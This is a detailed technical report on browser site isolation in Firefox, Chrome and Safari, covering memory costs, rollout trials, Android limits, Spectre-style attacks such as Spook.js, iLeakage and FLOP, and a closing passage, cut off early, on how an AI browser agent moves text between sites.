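- McCreight and Nika Layzell rewrote the tables that describe Firefox's internal functions to its scripts. The tables became part of the compiled program, so all processes could share one copy.
- Maglione moved text that Firefox displays in the user's language into shared memory.
- Felipe Gomes split up some of Firefox's scripts so that a process would load parts of them only when it needed them.
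- Doug Thayer reduced the number of threads that watch for a process that has stopped responding.

Maglione reported that memory per process had fallen by 3 to 4 MB over the previous month, including 1.1 to 1.9 MB of JavaScript memory, but warned that the measurements were noisy.

Some savings were much smaller than they looked. Jean-Yves Avenard pointed out that each process set up at least eight threads for playing media, each with 256 KB of working space, or 2 MB in all. Maglione replied that Windows, at least, reserves this space but supplies the memory only as a thread uses it. The overhead was probably about 25 KB per thread, so removing the idle threads would save about 200 KB.

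In a follow-up newsletter, Rahm listed 14 changes by Maglione that made scripts load later and together saved 405 KB, an average of 29 KB each. Some other savings were larger than Maglione's table had allowed for. A smaller default working space for threads saved about 3 MB per process on Linux, and a smaller cache of drawn characters saved 10 MB on macOS.

The developers recorded possible savings in a tracking list, bzbarsky's *[meta] Reduce content process memory overhead*. One early entry described an almost empty process in which a performance-measuring tool that nobody had switched on used about 6 percent of the measured memory. Years later, a developer found three tables that could have been built into the compiled program, but decided the change was not worth the time because they used only 7 KB in total.

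### How close Mozilla came to the target

Mozilla measured the memory that belonged to one content process alone, which is roughly what the computer would recover if the process closed. Mozilla's *Project Fission/Memory* gives these figures for a process displaying a blank page:

| Date | Windows | Linux | macOS | JavaScript's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 21.5 MB | 34.3 MB | 32.7 MB | 8.5 MB |
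| July 2018 | 20.8 MB | 33.6 MB | 31.7 MB | 8.0 MB |
| October 2018 | 15.0 MB | 20.7 MB | 21.4 MB | 5.3 MB |
| July 2019 | 15.1 MB | 19.5 MB | 24.6 MB | 4.1 MB |

Most of the improvement came between July and October 2018. Early in 2019 Mozilla moved its tests to machines with graphics processors, which raised the figures, so the last row understates the progress since October. JavaScript memory fell by half in 15 months.

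By September 2020 the overhead on Windows was 11.5 MB, according to Bone (2020). Bone was one of two engineers then working full-time on the problem. The easy savings were mostly gone, and Bone turned to Firefox's memory allocator, which allocates memory in slots of fixed sizes. A request for 12 bytes gets a 16-byte slot, and an empty 16-byte slot can't be used for a request for 32 bytes. In a process that had loaded one tiny page, empty slots took up 1.9 of 20.7 MB.

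Mozilla does not appear to have published a later figure below 10 MB, so it probably released site isolation without reaching the target. At 11.5 MB each, 100 processes have an overhead of 1.15 GB. In 2018 Maglione wrote that Fission would fail if the savings fell short, but also, when a colleague questioned the numbers, that an overhead of 1.1 GB might not prevent a release. The second statement proved more accurate. Linux and macOS were probably much further from the target, since they started higher and still had overheads of about 20 and 25 MB per process in 2019.

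### Trials and release

Mozilla first used the savings to raise the number of content processes from four to eight in Firefox 66. Rahm compared memory use in the test versions of Firefox 59 and 66 on 64-bit Windows. It was virtually unchanged at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and 9 percent higher at the 95th. The savings had therefore offset nearly all of the extra memory that four more processes needed.

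Site isolation itself went through about a year of trials on Nightly and Beta, the two main pre-release versions of Firefox.

| Start | Version | Users in the trial or release |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2020 | Nightly | 5% |
| 3 November 2020 | Nightly | 10% |
| March 2021 | Nightly | All, half of them with site isolation |
| March 2021 | Beta 88 | 10%, half of them with site isolation |
| 2021 | Beta 92 | 1,252,000, about half of them with site isolation |
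| 9 November 2021 | Firefox 94 and 95 | Gradual release to ordinary users |

Mozilla turned on site isolation remotely during the gradual release. It had planned to make the feature the built-in default in Firefox 96 but postponed this to Firefox 97, according to cpeterson in *Enable Fission pref by default in Firefox 97*. The change applied only to desktop, and site isolation is still off by default in ordinary releases of Firefox for Android.

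The trials were large enough to produce figures as detailed as Chrome's. Mozilla's *[Experiment] Pref-Flip Experiment*, the plan for the last Beta trial, lists total memory, page-loading time, and crashes per 1,000 hours of use among the measurements. But Mozilla mostly published general conclusions. Kochar (2020) reported in *Fission Newsletter #9* that memory and speed on Nightly were "within the noise level" of Firefox without site isolation. After a 2021 trial among ordinary users, Mozilla wrote that no performance or stability problem had stood out so far, but its data scientists were still analysing the results.

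Kochar's result on memory is surprising because Chrome's memory use had risen by 9 to 13 percent. This may be because Firefox already ran up to eight content processes without site isolation, more than Chrome's median user needed with it. People with only a few sites open may have needed few extra processes. Nightly's users, who volunteer to test unfinished software, may also have better computers than most people.

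Firefox did become slower for one group in the published results. In the Beta 89 trial, people whose browsers already drew new frames slowly waited about 10 to 15 percent longer for those frames with site isolation, according to cpeterson in *Fission CONTENT_FRAME_TIME_VSYNC regression vs e10s*. The slowdown was associated more with having 4 GB of memory or less than with a slow processor. Mozilla's engineers considered it minor and did not delay the release.

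### Starting processes in advance

In *Fission content process startup is slowing down pageload*, jesup reported that in early tests Firefox took a few hundred milliseconds to start a process before it could begin loading Google Docs, even on a fast Linux computer. Firefox therefore starts empty content processes in advance, as Chrome does.

Firefox keeps three spare processes by default, though the number can vary with the computer's memory, according to Mozilla's *Process Model*. Chrome had one in 2018. At 11.5 MB each, Firefox's three would use about 35 MB on Windows. On Linux, Nightly also uses a fork server, a process that has already loaded Firefox's main code and copies itself whenever the browser needs another process. This makes new processes start faster and use less memory.

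Three waiting processes are too few for a page with many iframes from different sites. In *Investigate why "cross_origin_pageload" benchmark is 7-10x slower with Fission than e10s*, cpeterson reported that site isolation increased the time for Mozilla's test of such a page from 100 to 700 milliseconds on Windows and from 150 to 3,000 on an old Mac Mini. Most of the delay occurred because Firefox had used up its waiting processes and had to start more. The engineers changed the test to start enough processes beforehand. That made it a better test of Firefox's other code, but someone who opened such a page would still have to wait.

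The same report said that the visible parts of a page usually appeared about 5 to 10 percent more slowly in laboratory tests. Some sites slowed more, including Netflix, which was about 17 percent slower on a Mac with recorded network data and 22 percent slower over a live connection, according to Mozilla's *Fission visual metrics regression on Mac for Netflix*.

Mozilla allowed Firefox to be slower with site isolation than the same version was without it. For example, its engineers cut the load time for a repeat visit to Amazon with site isolation from about 470 to 290 milliseconds, but another change had meanwhile made Firefox without site isolation even faster. cpeterson's *Fission's Amazon AWFY warm load time regression is mostly fixed* reports that the engineers decided to leave the remaining difference because people upgrading to Firefox 94 would still find Amazon about 100 milliseconds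 faster than before.

One engineer described the goal as making nothing noticeably worse. That is reasonable for users, but it hides part of the slowdown from site isolation, because improvements elsewhere in the browser can offset it. Chrome's field experiment avoided this problem because both groups used the same version.

### A limit of four processes per site

Firefox has to put different sites in different processes, but Mozilla could choose how many processes a single site may use. In 2019 Layzell set the limit to one. nika then prevented users from raising it in *Lock the dom.ipc.processCount.webIsolated pref*, because with a higher limit, Firefox at the time would have put pages from the same origin in different processes, causing serious faults.

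If Firefox allows only one process per site, ten tabs from the same site must share it. Mozilla compared limits of one and four on Nightly, found the early results promising, and raised the limit to four on desktop computers in September 2021, as cpeterson recounts in *Increase "dom.ipc.processCount.webIsolated" process limit per site to something greater than 1*. The engineers wanted Firefox eventually to consider memory use when deciding whether to start another process, but postponed this until after the release.

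In Mozilla's automated tests, the higher limit reduced JavaScript memory by 2 to 4 percent. It also made the test with many iframes 29 percent slower, according to aesanu in *200.07*. Mozilla treated the slowdown as a bug it had to fix before releasing site isolation, and fixed it in Firefox 94.

Chrome's soft limit in 2018 allowed more processes per site. Someone with 50 tabs open from one site could have 50 processes for them in Chrome but usually only four in Firefox, where the tabs were therefore more likely to slow each other down.

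The limit does not help people who open many different sites. According to a comment on Mozilla's bug tracker, quoted by Perrin (2023), users can change the number of processes per site but cannot limit the total. They could limit the total before site isolation. A user named Rotem complained on Mozilla's support forum that after an update each Firefox profile had 20 to 50 processes, with no way to control the number, and turned site isolation off.

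### Closing pages to avoid a crash

Firefox can also recover memory by unloading a tab, which removes the page from memory but leaves the tab in the tab bar. Firefox loads the page again when the user returns to it. In 2018 Maglione expected Firefox to need to unload some tabs with site isolation, and warned that the browser would become less responsive the more it unloaded.

Mozilla had tried this before but could not find a good balance between saving memory and annoying people with the delay when a tab reloaded. In Firefox 93, released shortly before site isolation, it limited unloading to cases where the browser was about to crash. Mozilla's *Tab Unloading in Firefox 93* describes how this works on Windows:

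1. Windows notifies Firefox that little physical memory is free, apparently about 6 percent.
2. Firefox begins checking how much more memory Windows is able to promise to programs. Windows can run out of this allowance while physical memory is still free, and then refuses further requests, which crashes programs.
3. If the allowance falls below a set level, Firefox unloads one tab, waits briefly and checks again.

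Firefox first unloads the tab that has gone unused the longest. It is less likely to unload pinned tabs and tabs with sound or a video call, and it never unloads the foreground tab. When an unloaded tab reloads, Firefox restores the scroll position and form text.

In a month-long trial on Nightly, unloading tabs significantly reduced crashes overall, and people could use the browser for longer. Average memory use rose because browsers that would once have crashed kept running. Crashes from running out of memory also increased, which the engineers could not fully explain. They suspected that Firefox sometimes started unloading too late, since unloading a tab takes some memory.

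Several readers objected in the comments below the announcement. An unloaded mail or messaging tab cannot notify its user of new messages, and a page cannot reload without an internet connection. Reloading can also replace the version of a page that someone wanted to keep, or undo changes such as collapsed replies. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had worked on the feature, answered that Firefox unloads a tab only when it would otherwise crash, which would unload every tab. Users who prefer to risk a crash can turn unloading off in Firefox's advanced settings.

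## Where was the cost too high to pay in full?

Chrome and Firefox isolate every site on desktop computers, but not by default on phones. Chrome for Android mainly isolates sites where a user is likely to have an account, and Mozilla leaves site isolation off in the ordinary release of Firefox for Android. Apple had apparently not released it in Safari by September 2026. On desktop computers with little memory and many open tabs, people can still notice the extra processes.

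### Why phones are harder

Phones usually have less memory than desktop computers and fewer or slower processor cores, so an extra renderer process takes a larger share of the memory and is less likely to run in parallel with the others. In Chrome's 2018 experiment on Windows, each extra process used very roughly 28 to 42 MB. If the figure were the same on a phone, ten extra processes would use about 14 to 21 percent of the memory on a 2 GB phone, compared with 3 to 5 percent on an 8 GB computer.

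When memory runs short, Android ends background processes, and a page that was running in one has to reload when the user returns to it. According to the Chromium project, Chrome sets no soft process limit on Android and relies on the operating system to discard processes. The extra memory that site isolation uses can therefore make tabs reload more often.

Discarding pages also gives Chrome fewer chances to share processes. On a desktop, advertisements from the same company can share a process across ten open news pages. If a phone keeps only one of those pages in memory, Chrome needs as many advertisement processes for that page as it would for all ten.

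### Chrome isolates the sites people log in to

While developing site isolation, Chrome's engineers considered isolating only the sites that users were likely to log in to. They rejected this on desktop because isolating every site was simpler, protected more, and performed well enough, according to Chromium's design document. They returned to the idea for Android.

The Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (October 2019) announced site isolation on Android, with Chrome 77. Google had enabled it for 99 percent of users whose devices had at least 2 GB of memory. It raised Chrome's total memory use by about 3 to 5 percent in practice. Colwell (2019) noted in *Turn on default SiteInstance by default* that the engineers had also changed Chrome for Android to use fewer processes for sites that did not need isolation.

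Chrome has to guess which sites hold private data, and Google has added to the signs it looks for.

| Version | Chrome for Android isolates a site if |
|---|---|
| 77 (2019) | The user has entered a password there |
| 77 (2019) | It is on Google's list of sites where mobile users most often enter passwords |
| 92 (2021) | The user has logged in through another company, for example with "Sign in with Google" |
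| 92 (2021) | Its server sends a Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy (COOP) header with any value except the default |
| By 137 (2025) | The user has submitted a form there |

Chrome keeps each user's own list of sites to isolate on the device and deletes it when the user clears the browsing history or other site data. When a user first enters a password on a site, Chrome isolates that site only on later visits, unless it already qualifies in another way. Chrome adds sites that send the COOP header only after the user has interacted with them, and favours those used recently so that the list does not grow too long.

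Suppose someone with a 3 GB phone has logged in to `my-bank.com` and has read a health forum without creating an account. A malicious page embeds both sites in iframes. Chrome runs the bank's iframe in a process locked to `my-bank.com`, but it runs the forum's iframe in the same unlocked process as the malicious page, where a Spectre attack could read the forum's data. If the forum uses a cookie to remember which topics the visitor has read, the attacker might learn those topics.

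An attacker who takes over a renderer is also harder to contain on Android. On desktop, every process that runs web pages is locked to one site, so the browser process can refuse any request for another site's data. On Android, an unlocked process may hold pages from many sites, so the browser process can refuse it only the data of sites that require their own process. The attacker can generally obtain data from all the others. Chrome 77 introduced the desktop checks without an Android equivalent. Chromium has since described the weaker checks for unlocked processes, but Reis and colleagues still write on the project's page that Chrome detects and terminates misbehaving renderers only on desktop.

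In July 2021 Google (2021) wrote that isolating all sites was still "too costly for most Android devices". According to its data, the isolation added in Chrome 92 had no noticeable effect on overall memory use or speed. Google also switched off the V8 compiler's slow Spectre protections on Android, as it already had on desktop. This clearly benefited a bank with its own process, but the health forum lost a partial defence without getting its own process.

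Google advised websites that wanted protection to send the COOP header. This saves some of the phone's memory but makes more work for the website's developers, who have to check that the header does not break their pop-up windows for payment or login.

People who expect to be attacked can have every site isolated. Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* describes a security mode for users such as journalists and elected officials, available on Android 16 with Chrome 137 or later. The mode isolates all sites on devices with at least 4 GB of memory. It also turns off V8's optimizing compilers, so its users accept slower performance on some websites as well as the memory overhead of isolation. Others can isolate all sites through Chrome's experimental settings, and companies can do it by policy.

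By June 2026, Chrome's protection varied by platform as follows:

| Where Chrome runs | Sites with their own process |
|---|---|
| Windows, macOS, Linux, ChromeOS | All |
| Android, 4 GB or more, with Advanced Protection | All |
| Android, 2 GB or more, normal settings | Selected sites |
| Android, less than 2 GB | None |
| Android WebView, which other apps use to show web pages | None |
| iPhone and iPad | None |

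Some rows have causes other than memory. Android WebView does not yet support multiple renderer processes or out-of-process iframes, so someone who opens a link inside another app may have no site isolation, even on an expensive phone. Chrome for iOS uses Apple's WebKit engine, so its site isolation depends on Apple's progress.

The 3 to 5 percent overhead is not directly comparable with the 9 to 13 percent on desktop, because it comes from different devices and a design that isolates fewer sites. Google does not appear to have published the overhead of isolating every site on Android, so outsiders cannot check how far it is from acceptable. Google judged in 2021 that most devices could not support full isolation, and phones have gained memory since. It evidently considers full isolation workable on devices with 4 GB of memory for people who choose stronger protection, though they may tolerate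 more reloading than other users would.

### Firefox for Android has the architecture but not the isolation

In January 2026, Mozilla appeared to have gone further than Google. A forum post, *Site Isolation (Fission) now appears to be active in Firefox on Android* (2026), reported that Firefox 147 had turned on site isolation by default. It quoted the release notes, where Mozilla promised protection against Spectre "using the same Site Isolation safeguards already in use by desktop Firefox".

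By mid-September Mozilla was describing a more limited change. In *Fission goes live on Android*, the Mozilla employee owlish explained that Firefox for Android had run on the Fission architecture since version 147, but that site isolation was turned off in the release version. Nightly, the test version, had partial isolation. The architecture lets Firefox divide a page among processes, and a separate setting determines which sites Firefox divides. Moving Android to this architecture let Mozilla's engineers maintain one version of the code instead of two and bring more of the engine's features to Android.

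Users of the release version could turn on partial isolation in Firefox Labs, a menu of optional experiments. The announcement also listed partial isolation for Beta and full isolation for Nightly, but Mozilla later replied that the experiment was limited to the release version.

One user who tried Firefox's site isolation experiment opened about six tabs from four websites and found several of the tabs in a process labelled "Shared web process". Mozilla replied that this was expected because the experiment isolates only "high value" sites. The approach resembles Chrome's, but the discussion did not explain how Firefox decides which sites are high value.

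The staff explanation is later and more specific than the release notes, so it is the better guide to what Firefox did in September 2026. Ordinary users who had not joined the experiment did not have site isolation. Mozilla aims to make it the default but has not announced a date.

Mozilla still has to check more than memory use. It asked volunteers to report crashes, battery use, slow pages and missing entries in the browsing history. One user, Elle, wrote that Firefox had become much slower and used much more battery, and Mozilla asked which device Elle had. A single complaint cannot show how common the problem is, especially as Elle already considered Firefox much slower than Chromium-based browsers.

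### Safari is still being rebuilt

Safari's engineers have been doing much of the site isolation work that Chrome's engineers finished in 2018. According to WebKit's documentation, without site isolation WebKit loads an iframe from another site in the same process as the page around it. Safari then relies on checks inside that process, and researchers exploited this kind of sharing in the iLeakage attack. Apple did add the consent condition on SharedArrayBuffer.

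WebKit's design for site isolation is similar to Chrome's, with a copy of the frame tree in each process. The engineers planned the work in three steps:

1. Put the frames from each site in their own process.
2. Fix the features that this breaks.
3. Fix the loss of speed that the second step causes.

In January 2025 the engineers were on the second step. Most of the remaining bugs arose because code could no longer follow a pointer to another frame. The engineers could replace some of these pointers with a message to the other process. In other cases they could send information to every process in advance, but only if the information was not sensitive.

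To find broken features, they reused WebKit's layout tests, of which there are about 90,000. A test program runs each test in an iframe from another site, with site isolation off and then on, and compares the results. A difference usually means that a feature does not yet work across processes.

Apple had tracked the project internally for "quite some time" before Wilander (2025) opened a public entry for it in *Process isolation for cross-site frames (Site Isolation)*. By the middle of 2026 the engineers were preparing for a release:

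- In May, Liu (2026), in an entry on WebKit's bug tracker, proposed a way to test WebKit as if site isolation were already the default. In June Jenner (2026), in *[Site Isolation] Update all bots to use `--site-isolation-enabled-by-default`*, asked for all the automated test machines to use it.
- Also in June, Suzuki (2026), in *[Site Isolation] Enable MultiProcessBackForwardCache automatically when Site Isolation is active*, adapted the store of recently visited pages that lets the back button show a page without reloading it. With site isolation, one such page can occupy several processes.
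- In July, Protyasha (2026), in *EmbeddedPDFHUDSiteIsolation test suite should toggle SiteIsolationSharedProcessEnabled*, wrote that a mode with more process reuse might soon become the default, to improve performance. Protyasha wanted separate tests for it because reuse could hide faults in site isolation.

None of these entries announces a release, and the first two would make little sense if site isolation were already on by default. In June 2026 Chromium's guide still listed WebKit as lacking the feature. When WebKit (2026) introduced Safari 27.0 on 17 September, neither the opening summary nor the list of topics mentioned site isolation. The omission is weak evidence by itself, because Apple made hundreds of changes in that version and could have included this one without giving it a heading. Together, the evidence suggests Safari users did not yet have site isolation by default in September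 2026.

Apple's delay does not show that Safari would use too much memory. WebKit's engineers had left dealing with the loss of speed until last, and they do not appear to have published measurements of it. So far, the documented burden is years of engineering work, which Google had completed by 2018 and Mozilla by 2021.

### Desktop computers with little memory

Google made no exception for desktop computers with little memory when it released site isolation, but it did when it later began giving each origin its own process. A laptop with 4 GB of memory isolates every site, while a phone with 4 GB isolates only selected sites by default. On a 4 GB computer, the extra memory measured in the 2018 experiment would be about 2 percent of the total at the median and 12 percent at the 99th percentile. People with such computers may keep fewer pages open, so these percentages do not measure the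 increase on their computers.

Process sharing removed some of the overhead for everyone. The spare process only hides process startup time, and only on computers with enough memory. Firefox's slower drawing was also associated with low memory.

Complaints such as Rotem's, about the number of Firefox processes, show how this can look to someone with many pages open. But they can't be used to estimate how many people have the problem, because people who notice nothing have no reason to write to a support forum.

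Desktop users can still turn site isolation off, as Rotem did. The Chrome setting that does this is meant for diagnosing faults. Google labels it "not recommended", and it does not work if a company requires isolation by policy. Turning isolation off frees memory but allows pages from different sites to share a process again.

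## How much protection did site isolation buy?

On desktop computers, site isolation greatly reduces the data an attacker can reach by exploiting a renderer bug or using Spectre. Chrome's engineers left some data exposed, either to save memory or to keep existing websites working, and researchers have since read some of it.

### Bugs that let one site read another

Reis and colleagues examined security bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018 and found 94 that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy and read another site's documents. Site isolation keeps those documents out of the attacker's process, so these bugs no longer expose them. The team inferred this from the design and did not report testing each bug. The design's exceptions therefore apply. For example, such a bug can still expose another origin on the same site if the two share a process.

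The team also received fewer new reports of such bugs, with nine in the six months before the 2018 launch and two in the six months after. Nine was typical, since 94 bugs in five years is about nine every six months. If each of the 11 reports had been equally likely to arrive before or after the launch, two or fewer would have arrived afterwards only about 3 percent of the time, so the fall was probably not due to chance.

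The drop in reported bugs may still be a poor measure of how many Chrome contained. Site isolation made these bugs less valuable on desktop without repairing the renderer's code, so researchers had less reason to look for them, and Reis and colleagues expected attention to shift to other kinds. The counts also don't measure how many attackers had used such bugs or how many thefts site isolation prevented. Google continued to fix these bugs, partly because they were still useful against phones without site isolation.

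After the launch, the team saw other kinds of bugs:

- Some let an attacker get around site isolation itself, for example by making two sites share a process.
- Fourteen let an attacker steal images or media from other sites, which Chrome does not isolate.
- Five revealed information through the timing of events that a page can observe across processes, such as the moment when an iframe finishes loading.

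Google pays researchers who report ways around site isolation. In their 2019 slides, Reis and colleagues describe two that Google had fixed. One let any renderer process read or delete databases that other origins had stored in the browser. The other let an attacker run code in another site's process, and Google paid $8,000 for the report. In both cases the attacker's renderer gave a false origin, and the browser process didn't check it.

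Site isolation relies on many separate checks to protect against an attacker who controls a renderer, and any of them may be missing or wrong. It doesn't need these checks to protect against Spectre, because a Spectre attacker can't send forged messages.

By Chrome 76, the checks also covered saved passwords, stored data and pages that forbid other sites from embedding them. But renderer processes still enforced most restrictions on sandboxed iframes, so an attacker who controlled a renderer process could ignore those restrictions.

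### Attacks inside and outside a process

Reis and colleagues also compared site isolation with coarser timers and compiler changes, using a published catalogue of Spectre and Meltdown attacks. The table groups attacks with the same results.

| Attack | Location of the secret data | Site isolation | Coarser timers | Compiler changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre-PHT and Spectre-BTB (wrongly predicted branches and jumps) | Attacker's process | Protects | Partly | Protect |
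| Spectre-RSB (wrongly predicted returns from functions) | Attacker's process | Protects | Partly | Partly |
| Spectre-STL (variant 4) | Attacker's process | Protects | Partly | No |
| Meltdown-RW, Meltdown-PK and Meltdown-BR | Attacker's process | Protects | Partly | No |
| Spectre-PHT and Spectre-BTB | Outside it | No | Partly | Protect |
| Spectre-RSB | Outside it | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meltdown-US, Meltdown-P, Meltdown-GP and Meltdown-NM | Outside it | No | Partly | No |

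Meltdown attacks exploit work that a processor does after an instruction causes an error. The three Meltdown attacks on data in the attacker's own process affect only browsers that use certain hardware features.

Site isolation protects against every attack in the table on data in the attacker's process, including variant 4, which compiler engineers had been unable to mitigate. It doesn't protect against any of the attacks on data in another process or in the kernel, so Chrome relies on processor and operating system vendors to stop those. Vendors can remove kernel memory from a program's address space, as they did against the original Meltdown attack, or update the processor's microcode. Some newer attacks may also require them to keep untrusted programs from running alongside others on the same processor core.

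Reis and colleagues consider this a sensible division of work. The operating system and the hardware can enforce a boundary between processes, but only the browser can identify which data inside a process belongs to which website, so it has to put the websites in separate processes.

The table also shows a disadvantage of removing the compiler changes. Reis and colleagues credit these changes with protecting against two Spectre attacks on data outside the process, so where Chrome removed them, it gave up that protection and relied more heavily on the operating system and the hardware.

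Site isolation also does not restrict software that a user has allowed to read several sites, such as a browser extension or an AI agent.

### What Chrome left within reach

Most of the remaining gaps come from decisions that Chrome's engineers made to save resources or avoid breaking websites.

| Data an attacker might still read | Why Chrome left it exposed |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video from other sites | Moving them out of the page's process would have been complex and required many more drawing surfaces |
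| Scripts and style sheets from other sites | Pages commonly need to load them |
| HTML, JSON and XML files that Chrome cannot recognize with confidence | Blocking them would have broken pages that use mislabelled scripts |
| Other origins on the same site | Older pages relied on `document.domain`, and sharing reduced the number of processes |
| Data in other extensions, until 2021 | Extensions shared processes to save memory |
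| Many sites where the user has not logged in, on Android | Isolating every site would have used too much memory |

Private images are a more serious gap than private scripts. Before Spectre, attackers could already infer some of the contents of another site's script, so developers had reason to keep secrets out of scripts. Developers had less reason to worry about private images, because a page could display another site's image but had no ordinary way to read it.

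### Google's demonstration in 2021

In March 2021, Röttger and Janc published a web page whose JavaScript used Spectre to read memory from the page's own Chrome process. It read about 1,000 bytes per second in Chrome 88 on an Intel processor, and worked on several other processors, including Apple's M1, without major changes.

Another version read 60 bytes per second with a clock that ticked once a millisecond or less often. The V8 engineers' earlier JavaScript attack read a little over 10 bytes per second with a coarse clock. The new version could amplify the timing difference after reading the secret only once, which helps when repeated reads give unreliable results.

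The demonstration did not read another website's data. As Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues pointed out in *Spook.js* (2022), the demonstration could also reach only a 4-gigabyte section of the process's memory, and cookies, passwords and page contents are often stored elsewhere. It therefore confirmed that JavaScript can read memory it should not, which is the reason for site isolation, but it did not test whether site isolation protected other sites' data.

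Google responded mainly with advice to web developers. Röttger and Janc recommended headers that stop other sites from loading private files or keeping a connection to a page's window. They also released Spectroscope, a prototype browser extension to help developers find files that may need this protection.

### Spook.js and pages that share a process

Agarwal and colleagues read private data from other pages in Chrome 89 with site isolation on. Their attack, Spook.js, could reach all the memory in its renderer process. It read about 500 bytes per second with around 96 percent accuracy on Intel and Apple processors. The researchers could not complete the attack on AMD processors.

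Spook.js works only if the attacker can publish JavaScript on the same site as the page they want to read and Chrome runs both pages in one process. The researchers could get the pages to share a process by opening many tabs, because Chrome then shares processes to save memory. The pages could also share a process when one opened the other in a new window.

Agarwal and colleagues showed that these conditions can occur on real websites:

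- A personal page on a university's site read bank account numbers and pay information from the staff portal, which was open in another tab.
- A blog on Tumblr read a username and password that the LastPass password manager had filled in on Tumblr's login page.
- A page made with Google Sites read a private picture from Google Photos after the user had opened the picture in its own tab. Google stored both the page's code and the picture under `googleusercontent.com`.

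The Google example shows that developers may not realize which content shares a site. Someone who uploads a picture to `google.com` has no reason to expect Google to store it on the same site as strangers' web pages.

The researchers also turned Spook.js into a browser extension that required no permissions. Chrome put it in the same process as LastPass, where it read the user's master password. For someone who installed such an extension, this was worse than the attacks between pages, because the master password unlocks all of the user's saved passwords.

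In July 2021, Google stopped extensions from sharing processes with one another, according to The Hacker News' *New Spook.js Attack Bypasses Google* (2021). Bitbucket, which hosts users' code and web pages, joined the public list of domain endings, so browsers now treat its users' pages as separate sites. Agarwal and colleagues advised website owners to serve JavaScript written by users from a different domain than private content.

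Other Chromium-based browsers had the same weakness. Spook.js read 381 bytes per second in Microsoft Edge and 504 in Brave. The researchers observed that Firefox also put pages from the same site in one process, but they did not adapt the attack to Firefox's different JavaScript engine.

Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, said in The Record's *New CPU side channel attack takes aim at Chrome's Site Isolation feature* that "sites that are properly isolated remain out of reach". The problem was Chrome's assumption that all pages of a site trust one another, which does not suit a university or a blogging service, where strangers can publish pages.

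Chrome later moved to a separate process for each origin, which should stop the attack between the university pages if they have different host names. Two pages on the same host name could still share a process. Developers can also request separation by sending the `Origin-Agent-Cluster` header, but Chromium warns that this is "not a security guarantee", because Chrome may not always honour the request.

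A common server-side defence has the same limit. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) examined four policies that a server can use to refuse requests based on headers that browsers attach. The strictest refuses all requests from other sites, which fully protects against pages on those sites that try to load private content and infer what it contains. But three of the four policies, including the strictest, offer no protection against an attacker on the same site. The fourth ignores the header that distinguishes same-site requests from cross-site ones.

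### iLeakage and Safari's pop-ups

Safari did not have site isolation, but it was stricter than Chrome about keeping tabs in separate processes. *iLeakage* (Kim, van Schaik and colleagues, 2023) reports opening 177 tabs on a MacBook, the most Safari would allow, without any two sharing a process. Opening many tabs would therefore not have helped an attacker in Safari as it did in Chrome.

Safari ran a pop-up window in the same process as the page that opened it, even if the two came from unrelated sites. An attacker's page could therefore open Gmail in a pop-up and read it with a Spectre attack, without the attacker having to publish anything on Google's site. The user only had to visit the attacker's page. For the attack to reach private data, the user also had to be logged in to the service already or have a password manager that filled in their password.

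Kim and colleagues read emails, text messages and a Google password that LastPass had filled in. The attack worked on Macs, iPhones and iPads with default settings, and affected other iPhone browsers because Apple required them to use WebKit. It read about 23 to 35 bits per second with at least 90 percent accuracy. At 30 bits per second, a 16-character password would take a little over four seconds to read once the attacker had found it in memory.

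The researchers also built slower Spectre demonstrations for Safari, Firefox and Tor Browser that checked which of two operations finished first instead of using a clock. These demonstrations did not steal data from other sites, but they show that even removing every clock from the browser would not reliably stop Spectre.

Kim and colleagues told Apple about iLeakage in September 2022. Apple developed a way to run pop-ups from other sites in separate processes and released it in a test version of Safari. The researchers confirmed that it stopped the theft.

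When the researchers published the iLeakage attack in 2023, Apple offered this protection only on Macs, where it was off by default and unstable, according to SecurityWeek's *iLeakage Attack Exploits Safari to Steal Sensitive Data From Macs, iPhones*. Apple said it would address the problem further in its next scheduled software release. SecurityWeek reported no evidence that anyone had used iLeakage in a real attack, which would have required considerable expertise.

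Websites could protect themselves by sending a Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy header, which made Safari run them in a separate process. Kim and colleagues checked 5,609 addresses on or linked from the home pages of 100 popular websites, and only 113, or 2 percent, sent the header with the right value. Their survey left out pages that required a login, which may have been more likely to send it. Still, the result suggests that a defence that is on by default protects many more people than one each website has to adopt.

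### Newer attacks on Apple processors

*FLOP* (Kim, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack that reads memory in both Chrome and Safari, which allows a more direct comparison between them. The attack exploits a feature of recent Apple processors that predicts a value from memory before it arrives. When the prediction is wrong, the processor can briefly run past a program's safety checks.

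In Chrome, site isolation limited what the attacks could reach. The attacker's code had to be on the same site as any page it read, Claburn reported for The Register. Safari lacked this protection. The attacks used the same processor weakness in both browsers, so the difference in results is stronger evidence for site isolation than the number of bug reports.

CASA's *Security Vulnerabilities Discovered in Apple Processors*, a summary from the researchers' university, warned that browser attacks could expose credit card details, search histories and calendar events. It also described SLAP, a related attack by the same team that exploits another kind of prediction in Apple processors. The team reported SLAP to Apple in May 2024, according to Open Web Advocacy's *SLAP and FLOP*. Apple asked for more time before publication, but when the researchers published 250 days after their report, it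 still had not told them when it would provide a fix.

Firefox's memory is also vulnerable to speculative attacks. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) reviews earlier research, including two such attacks on Firefox, one that could read arbitrary memory and one that stole login tokens from web applications.

Neither Spook.js nor FLOP gave an attacker access to unrelated sites in Chrome. Agarwal and colleagues cautioned that this does not prove unrelated sites are safe from one another, because researchers have found many speculative attacks and browsers are complex.

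## What happens to the boundary when an AI agent works across sites?

A browser agent can carry data from one site to another while every process boundary stays intact. The agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Unlike a script on a web page, it can read several sites in one task without the sites' permission. When it clicks "Send" or "Buy", the site receives the user's login cookies and treats the click as the user's own.

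### Following one email through the browser

Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, give the example of a user with a news article in one tab and Gmail in another. The user asks the agent to send an email that summarizes the article. The browser is BrowserOS, an open-source browser based on Chromium with a built-in agent. The article's text travels as follows:

1. The article is in the news site's renderer process. A script belonging to the agent's software runs in that process and reads the text.
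2. The browser process passes the text to a background process, which runs the agent's own code and no web pages.
3. The background process sends the text and the user's request to an AI model, which writes the email and chooses the next actions.
4. The browser process passes those actions to Gmail's renderer process, where the agent fills in the message and clicks "Send".

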